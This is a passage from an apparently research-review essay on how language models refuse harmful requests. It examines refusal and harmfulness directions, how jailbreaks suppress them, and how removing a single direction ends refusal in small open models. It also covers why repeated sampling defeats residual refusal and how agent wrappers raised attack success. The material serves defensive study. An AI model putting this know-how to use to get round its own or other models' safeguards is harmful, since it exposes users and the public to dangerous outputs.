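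Zhao, Huang and colleagues also conclude from the cake example that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The bomb example undermines this, because there the same direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", and it would be odd to infer that it had made the model judge bombs harmless. More likely, the direction promotes negative words whatever the question, in which case the "No" about the cake doesn't reveal the model's judgement.

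In the comments on a forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may not produce a "true refusal" and may work in a shallower way, by directly eliciting refusal tokens. The researcher thereby conceded much to the wording-habit reading, at least as an account of the refusal direction.

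The test has given mixed results in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's answers and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with a controlled strength and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed none of Llama's answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The study's causal evidence therefore comes only from Qwen.

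### What different attacks weaken

Zhao, Huang and colleagues used the same two positions to study jailbreaks. The refusal signal was weak overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some jailbreaks. A detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion attacks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

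These results come from observing hidden states without changing them, so the harmfulness signal may partly reflect a request's topic. Even so, the suppressed-disposition reading predicts this combination of a strong harmfulness signal and a weak refusal signal.

Other attacks also appear to weaken the harmfulness signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears in the model's hidden states. The paper also found that a direction extracted from one type of jailbreak could be used to counter quite different types, which suggests that many attacks share a mechanism. But it describes the evidence on harmfulness as correlational. The reduction was less clear in one model, MPT 7B, and the size of the reduction didn't track how often an attack succeeded.

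*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* reports a conflicting older result from Zou and colleagues, who found that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. The results may conflict partly because of where researchers measure the model's perception of harm. If they measure it close to the reply, where refusal is forming, they can mistake a weaker refusal for a weaker perception of harm.

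*HARC* measures the refusal and harmfulness directions at separate tokens and still finds both patterns. Some types of attack suppress the refusal direction and others suppress the harmfulness direction, and the types form separate groups when plotted on the two scales. An attack that lowers only the refusal signal acts like a mask over the objection, while one that lowers the harmfulness signal is more like the pharmacist's unfamiliar brand name, which never triggers the objection.

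### Cones, kinds of refusal and local repairs

The name "refusal direction" suggests that each model has only one. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that control refusal and together form what they call a concept cone. A cone contains every combination of its basic directions with non-negative weights:

$$\{\lambda_1 r_1 + \lambda_2 r_2 + \dots + \lambda_n r_n : \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

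Two basic directions form the edges of a wedge, and any direction inside the wedge has some effect on refusal. A study that finds one direction may be describing only part of the mechanism.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned safety, such as declining to help with crime, while others had nothing to do with harm, such as declining a request that is too vague or needs abilities the model lacks. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were almost unrelated.

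Yet adding any of them made Gemma refuse almost everything, including at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The directions differed mainly in the style of the responses they produced. The direction for vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, while one for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma stress that it isn't human. Joad and colleagues also used a tool that breaks hidden states into many small features, and found a core of features common to all eleven kinds and a longer list tied to particular styles or subjects.

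A signal that makes a model refuse nearly everything can't itself contain the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so that distinction must come from elsewhere in the model. Residual probability on "Sorry" may also belong to a refusal unrelated to harm, such as "Sorry, I don't understand."

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* questions whether one explanation covers all jailbreaks. For each successful attack, Kumar and Ahuja took the hidden states for the plain request, which the model had refused, and copied small parts of them into the hidden states for the attacked prompt. Each replacement changed one interpretable feature at one token. On average, about six replacements restored the refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, and about nine did in the larger Gemma 3 27B. Two earlier methods often failed to restore it after twenty.

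In Llama's early layers, most of the useful replacements were in the words of the request, but in its middle layers, most were in punctuation and the markers after the request. This fits Zhao, Huang and colleagues' account, in which the model registers harm at the request and forms the refusal afterwards.

The experiment is close to the test that the packed glass example called for, since it keeps the attack in the prompt and undoes its interference inside the model. However, the replacement pieces come from a prompt that the model refused, so they may insert a refusal instead of uncovering one. Making the same replacements in a harmless request with the same attack format would test for this. If the model refused that request too, the replacements would have supplied the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja also judge success by the first token alone, which is unreliable for some attacks.

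### Does refusal depend on harm or on morality?

A model could refuse because it detects harm, or because it draws on everything it has learned about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson compared these explanations in four open chat models. The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B and pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly.

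Reblitz-Richardson copied hidden-state information from one request in each pair to the other, then repeated this with only the part that lay along a limited number of moral directions. Those directions came from texts about moral and morally neutral behaviour. If $k$ is the number of directions, the measure is

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying only the top } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of copying everything}}$$

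The effects are movements along two internal directions, one for refusal and one for moral judgement, and not changes in the replies.

| Number of moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of effect on moral judgement | 5% | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Share of effect on refusal | 3% | 27% | 22% | 24% |

Copying more moral directions kept changing OLMo's moral judgement but stopped affecting refusal after the first three. Copying a single harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, slightly more than copying all sixteen moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on harm and very little on the model's wider moral knowledge.

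The numbers support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. If harm accounts for a third of the effect, most of the effect comes from something else, and the remaining differences in wording between the two requests are an obvious candidate. The sample is also small. The first experiment used 23 pairs, and a replication with 19 new pairs found a result in the same direction but was inconclusive on its own. Across all 42 pairs, the overall gap between judgement and refusal could still be zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to tell.

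OLMo's behaviour doesn't suggest that it weighs harm carefully either. On a set of requests with five levels of increasingly bad intent, it refused no more than 17% at any level.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement. Copying harm alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal, so Llama's refusals seem to draw on moral information beyond harm. The result for Qwen 2.5 7B was unclear, and the evidence for the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, is only correlational.

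OLMo's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also see when each direction developed. The moral directions had settled by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them by only about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine of just 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so safety training built most of it. The harmfulness direction may have started to form earlier, since *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining already steer the finished chat model a little. In OLMo at least, safety training seems to have added a new response to knowledge that the model largely had already.

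### Does the attack suppress something real?

The argument for suppression from these experiments has three premises:

1. Under some attacks, the harmfulness signal stays strong while the refusal signal weakens.
2. Without an attack, the harmfulness signal helps to cause refusal.
3. If a cause of refusal is still present and the refusal signal no longer follows, the attack has blocked the connection between them.

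The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, but it is observational and covers only some attacks. The argument doesn't apply where the harmfulness signal also falls.

Interventions support the second premise. Adding a harmfulness direction led to refusals in the Llama and Qwen models that Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested. In Sarvam-30B, it led to far more refusals of harmful requests than a random change did. Restoring the direction after an excuse could make Yong and Bach's reasoning model refuse again. However, the Llama replication failed, and harm explains a modest share of OLMo's refusal. The harmfulness signal is probably one of several causes of refusal, and its importance varies between models.

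One objection to the third premise is that a stronger push towards compliance might have outweighed refusal without blocking anything. That would explain cases in which the refusal signal is still strong when the model complies, as with Llama 2's refusal head. It doesn't explain Arditi and colleagues' result, in which the refusal signal fell to the level seen with harmless requests before the reply began.

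So some attacks on some models do interrupt a working connection between detecting harm and refusing. The connection is more than noise or a reaction to single words. But this is far from showing that the model values avoiding harm, since a smoke detector, which has no values, also has a suppressed response to danger when its siren is muffled.

### Is refusal a detachable gate?

The opposing argument starts from how easily researchers can remove refusal:

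1. Removing one direction ends refusal.
2. The rest of the model, including its understanding of harm, stays intact.
3. A value that was part of how the model makes decisions would not come away so cleanly.

If these premises hold, refusal is more like a separate last step, which developers can add or remove without changing what comes before it. Reblitz-Richardson tested the first two premises by removing a refusal direction from three models and having them judge 48 moral scenarios.

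| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Correct moral judgements, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

OLMo and Qwen fit the argument well, but Llama kept about half of its refusals and lost some of its ability to make moral judgements. Removing random directions barely affected that ability. At half-strength removal, Llama's moral judgement score had already fallen by 8 points while its refusal rate was still 90%, so the decline isn't a side effect of refusing less. Part of what Llama uses to judge right and wrong apparently lies along the same direction as its refusals.

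In GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it replies, no single direction stopped most refusals while keeping the text coherent. One stopped 4% of refusals, another stopped none, and a third stopped 88%, but only by making the text incoherent. Joad and colleagues found that about 30% to 50% of refusals unrelated to harm remained after they removed a safety direction. The first premise is therefore true of many small open models, but not of language models in general.

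Evidence for the second premise comes mostly from tests whose results wouldn't depend on values. A person who stopped caring about others could still do arithmetic and remember the capital of France. Correct answers to moral questions are more relevant, but they show only knowledge of right and wrong. Researchers need to test whether other cautious behaviour survives, such as giving warnings, leaving out a dangerous step or declining to call a harmful tool.

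The third premise is the weakest. If someone cuts the brake line of a careful driver's car, the car no longer stops at red lights, but the engine, steering and radio still work. This would not show that the driver never cared about other people, because cutting the line removed only the usual way of acting on that concern. We would learn more from what the driver did next. A careful driver would sound the horn, steer away from people and pull the handbrake. None of this would happen if an automatic system had been doing all the braking.

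### A value behind a single gate

The two arguments are compatible, and together they describe OLMo quite well. Pretraining teaches the model to recognize harm, and safety training adds a gate that turns this recognition, along with other cues, into a refusal. An attack can suppress a real signal at the gate even if the gate is a small part that researchers can remove. Residual refusal probability would then mostly measure how far the attack has stopped these signals from producing a refusal, and would provide little evidence about the signals themselves.

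The refusal direction could be activated by a value or only by recognition of harm. If the model has a value that affects refusals solely through this direction, removing the direction would make the model answer harmful requests while leaving the value in place. Tests that count refusals would give the same result for a model that never had the value. Refusal-removal experiments therefore can't rule out a value unless they also measure other behaviour.

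But a value that had an effect only through this gate would barely count as a value. It would appear in only one kind of behaviour even before the gate was removed, and if values are just dispositions, removing the gate would remove the value too. The possibility worth testing is that the model has a value that affects several kinds of behaviour, of which refusal is the most visible.

A useful experiment would remove the refusal direction and then give the model other ways to avoid harm, using requests of varying severity and harmless requests for comparison. If the model still avoided harmful tool calls or left out the most dangerous details, and did so more often as the harm grew, then the refusal direction would not be the only thing making it avoid harm. Arditi and colleagues' altered Gemma answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a baking-soda recipe, which may be an example of such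 avoidance or may only show that a small model couldn't give a better answer. The experiment would therefore have to check that the model could produce the dangerous information at all.

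## What each reading implies for robustness

Suppose refusal tokens keep 2% of the probability under some attack. If the attack suppresses a real disposition, the model already detects the harm, so training should strengthen the link between that detection and the model's behavior. The benefit should extend to attacks outside the training data, as long as the model still detects the harm. Attacks that prevent detection would work as well as before.

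If refusal is a habit of wording, the developer can train the model to keep its usual opening more reliably, but this protection fails once a reply starts some other way. Recovery training like Qi and colleagues' extends the protection further into the reply, but there is still a point after which it fails.

If the 2% is noise, amplifying it should make the model refuse harmless requests as often as harmful ones. Multiplying the odds of refusal by 50 raises a 2% probability to about 51%. If a harmless request in the same attack format also has a 2% probability of refusal, the model will refuse about half of those requests too. If the probability is only 0.1%, the model will refuse about 5% of them. Amplification can't create a difference between harmful and harmless requests that wasn't already there. The early-stopping rule that Park and colleagues tested had some of this problem, since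 it also halted many replies to harmless requests in an attack format.

The defences tested so far don't all favour the same reading. Checking for recognized harm during a reply stopped several kinds of attack. SafeDecoding, which amplifies refusal at the start of a reply, helped Vicuna greatly but Qwen hardly at all.

### Why leftover refusal is not a safety margin

A model that still refuses with 10% probability is not much safer than one that refuses with 2% probability if an attacker can ask repeatedly. If each sample refuses independently with probability $q$, the chance that all $n$ samples refuse is $q^n$, which shrinks quickly with $n$ when $q$ is this small.

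| Chance of refusal per sample | Chance that all 20 samples refuse | Average number of the 20 that don't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 50% | about one in a million | 10 |
| 2% | practically zero | 19.6 |

A model that refuses nine times out of ten looks fairly safe in a single test, but it refuses 20 attempts in a row only 12% of the time. Raising a model's refusal rate from 2% to 10% makes almost no difference, because an attacker who tries twice still gets at least one compliant response 99% of the time, compared with 99.96% before.

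Models with the same average refusal rate can also pose very different risks. One model might refuse each request with 90% probability on every attempt, while another might always refuse 90% of requests and never refuse the rest. After 20 attempts at each request, the first model will have refused every attempt for about 12% of requests, and the second for 90%. Testing each request only once isn't enough to distinguish the two models. Larsen found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 replies to the same request only 92.5% of the time.

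Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent Llama 2 repeated requests and showed that a single test can miss some of a model's behavior, even at an ordinary temperature and without an attack. They suggest that conventional alignment may provide "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion".

However, a model with a low refusal rate can still be well protected. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, explicitly refused only 46.0% of plain harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 2.7%. About half of its replies neither refused nor did what the request asked. A high refusal rate can also mislead. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests leading models on biological research prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but barely distinguished the prompts it should refuse from those it should answer.

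A model's disposition to avoid harm is separate from how well it resists attack. A model with a true disposition can still be easy to fool, just as a bank clerk who cares a great deal about fraud may hand money to anyone with a convincing story. A mere habit can make a model very reliable on the kinds of request it saw in training. A cash machine is reliable in this way, since it has no values but won't pay out without the right PIN.

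### Training that aims to go deeper

In 2026, several groups published training methods meant to extend safety beyond the opening of a reply. The three methods below teach the model to write explicit judgements about safety. As Lyu and colleagues argue, training has little to correct when a model already predicts the words well. A safety judgement in an unfamiliar format isn't predictable at first, so training on it may change the model more.

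*Beyond Safe Data* trains models to judge the safety of their own text, starting in pretraining. The researchers split web text into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labelled each passage safe or unsafe. They inserted each label after its passage and ended the text at the first unsafe label. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of this text, learned to judge what it had just written and to stop if it was unsafe. Fine-tuning used the same format. The table shows how often models gave harmful replies, depending on when they learned to judge their own text.

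| Stage with safety reflections | Harmful opening supplied | Optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Reflection in pretraining gave no protection unless fine-tuning continued it, so the model had not simply acquired a lasting aversion to harm. Spacing also mattered. When smaller models were given the opening of a reply, those trained with a reflection every 100 words produced harmful replies 21% of the time, compared with 27% to 39% for those trained with longer intervals. This fits a model that checks for harm at the points where it learned to do so.

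The method did not appear to make the model less helpful. The model answered 96.0% of ordinary instructions helpfully, compared with 93.7% for a standard safety-trained model. But this doesn't measure how often it would refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, because the instructions weren't chosen to sound that way.

The protection was also easy to train away. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave harmful replies 79.5% of the time. The rate was 7.0% if its developer could mix in a few safety examples and start each reply with the marker that opens a reflection. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this looks more like losing a disposition than masking one.

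*ShallowDefend* trains a model to describe the user's intent and write "COMPLY" or "REFUSE" before replying. One version rewards the model at the end of a conversation for giving the correct label followed by any reply. The table shows this version's results on conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request. XSB, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

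| | Safe replies | Safe replies to human-written attacks | XSTest false refusals | XSB false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, new format but no training | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama, trained | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3, new format but no training | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
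| Qwen3, trained | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The models refused more than half of XSB's harmless requests, which is a serious loss of helpfulness, though *ShallowDefend* calls it modest. The robustness gains extended to attacks outside the training data, as the suppressed-disposition reading predicts, but the rise in false refusals suggests that the models also became more cautious in general.

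In further tests, the researchers changed the label before the model wrote its reply. Untrained models gave only safe replies when the inserted label was "REFUSE" and mostly unsafe ones when it was "COMPLY". The trained models usually stayed safe even after "COMPLY", so they had learned more than to obey their own label. But when the researchers inserted "REFUSE" followed by the start of a harmful answer, the protection weakened as that text grew longer, quickly in Qwen3 and more slowly in Llama. *ShallowDefend* describes this protection as procedural.

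In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a reasoning model for identifying the risk in a request, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, making the answer agree with the reasoning, and offering useful advice when it refuses. They applied the method to models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, safe replies on two sets of harmful requests rose from 51.7% to 99.0%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced these refusals to 22.3% and safe replies to 96.1%.

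The largest model, DeepSeek-R1, is more informative about values. Before the training, on a benchmark that grades answers and reasoning separately, it answered safely 94.6% of the time, but its reasoning about the risk was sound only 38.0% of the time. Joshua May would call this moral performance without much moral competence. Training raised the figures to 98.8% and 73.0%. Some of that improvement may have come from new knowledge, because another model had written the grader a summary of the risks in each request. So the results can't show how much of the gain came from R1 acting on harm it already recognized.

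### Deeper values or a longer pattern

Sun and colleagues also compared their trained model with its base model token by token and found that the two diverged throughout replies to harmful requests but hardly at all on ordinary ones. They take this as evidence of deep alignment, in contrast to the early peak in divergence that Qi and colleagues found.

High divergence over many tokens shows only that training changed many predictions. A model trained to write every refusal as a sonnet would diverge from its base model in every line without any change in its values. Sun and colleagues trained their model to assess a request, justify a refusal and suggest an alternative, so we would expect sustained divergence even if it had only learned a longer routine.

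*EOPSA* (2026), which studies another form of safety training, classified the tokens on which two versions of a model diverged most. Function words and other stylistic tokens made up 71.0% of them. The other 29.0%, which concerned risk, intent or a change of course, accounted for 48.3% of the divergence. More than half of the apparent depth on this measure may therefore be stylistic.

A better measure is how much training lowers the probability of the words in a harmful answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured this for 200 unsafe replies, comparing ordinary preference optimization with a version that introduces examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged version suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly on average. It was also more robust when an attacker supplied the opening. A habit limited to the first few words can't explain that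 result, but a longer habit could, because the unsafe replies resembled those in the training data.

Changing the harm while keeping the format the same would help separate the two readings. A model that has learned only a longer routine should resist wherever the text resembles its training examples, regardless of how dangerous the next step is.

### The cost of closing every route to an answer

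False refusals rose in two of the three methods above, which raises the question of whether better protection must make a model less useful. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, argue that complete protection would, under certain conditions. They treat a request as a list of vectors $X$ that an attacker can change slightly, and define a refusal-escape direction as

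$$R_Y(X) = P_{\mathcal{U}(X)^\perp}\left(J(X)^{*}\,Y\right)$$

Here $Y$ is a direction in the final hidden state that leads from refusing towards answering. $J(X)^{*}Y$ is the change to the request that moves the hidden state fastest in that direction, and $P$ removes the part of that change that would alter the harmful meaning. The remaining change makes the model more likely to answer a request that it still represents as harmful.

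Suppose a request is described by only two numbers, and the model's readiness to answer rises by 3 for each unit of the first and by 4 for each unit of the second. If the harmful meaning depends only on the first number, the escape direction is (0, 4), and an attacker can make the model readier to answer by raising the second number without changing that meaning. The escape direction is zero only if small changes to the request affect refusal solely by changing the perceived harm.

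Their argument for a trade-off has four premises:

1. Some standard parts of a language model create escape directions for almost every harmful request unless special conditions hold.
2. To remove the escape directions completely, the model's attention and other adjustable layers would have to compensate exactly for all harmful requests in some region.
3. The functions involved are analytic, which means that two of them that agree throughout a small region agree everywhere in the connected region around it. Polynomials have this property.
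4. Useful answers to harmless requests in that larger region need the same layers to do something different.

It follows that no setting of the weights can both remove every escape direction and preserve those useful answers.

Chen, Liu and Cao acknowledge that they haven't proved the fourth premise for every model. In models that send different inputs through different groups of weights, the third premise holds only among inputs that take the same route, so the argument doesn't cover harmless requests that take another route. Most importantly, the theorem covers only the exact removal of escape directions. A developer may only need to make them too weak to exploit, and a polynomial can stay very close to zero over one interval and be large elsewhere. The theorem therefore doesn't imply any particular rate of false refusals.

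Their experiments used five open models and five kinds of attack. Nearly all the movement from refusing to answering followed the escape direction they had calculated. But they assumed that the models refused the plain request only because of its harmful meaning, so they counted any new influence on refusal as an escape. The experiments don't independently show that the models' understanding of harm stayed the same.

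In a toy experiment in *Beyond Safe Data*, small models learned which invented drugs cause which conditions, and had to refuse to name a drug that would cause a dangerous one. Removing all information about dangerous conditions from pretraining brought successful attacks close to zero but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. Safety reflections protected the models less, with 7.6% of attacks succeeding when researchers supplied the opening, but accuracy was 75%.

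One reason not to block every way of turning a refusal into an answer is that a model weighing harm against other considerations should sometimes answer because the benefit has grown, even if the danger has not changed.

### What carries over to frontier models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that begin their replies immediately. For a model that reasons first, the overall chance of refusing is an average over the reasoning $r$ that it might write:

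$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid x, r)$$

If 90% of a model's possible lines of reasoning about a request lead to near-certain refusal and 10% to near-certain compliance, the refusal probability at the first token of any one reply will be close to 100% or 0%, never 90%. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* deliberately studied requests like this, where the outcome varied greatly between lines of reasoning but hardly at all once the reasoning was complete. For such requests, the probability of "Sorry" after the reasoning gives almost no information about how often the model refuses.

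Reasoning models also differ in whether their refusal signal collapses late. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found this collapse in models that did badly on safety tests, but little or none of it in models with stronger safety training, such as Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3. A developer who finds a suppressed refusal signal in one model therefore can't assume that another model has one.

Robustness also depends on the software around a model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* tested GPT-5.5 with an attack in which another model rewrites the request. On its own, GPT-5.5 refused 80% of the time and the attack succeeded 2% of the time. Inside two chemistry agents, it refused 6% and 8% of the time, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time in both. Even a good measurement of residual refusal in the bare model would not have revealed this difference.

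Outside researchers usually can't see a frontier model's full next-token distribution, so they estimate refusal rates by sampling. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 samples. That is enough to detect common failures but not to rule out rare ones. Fifty refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 20 attempts would get past refusal at least once about 70% of the time.
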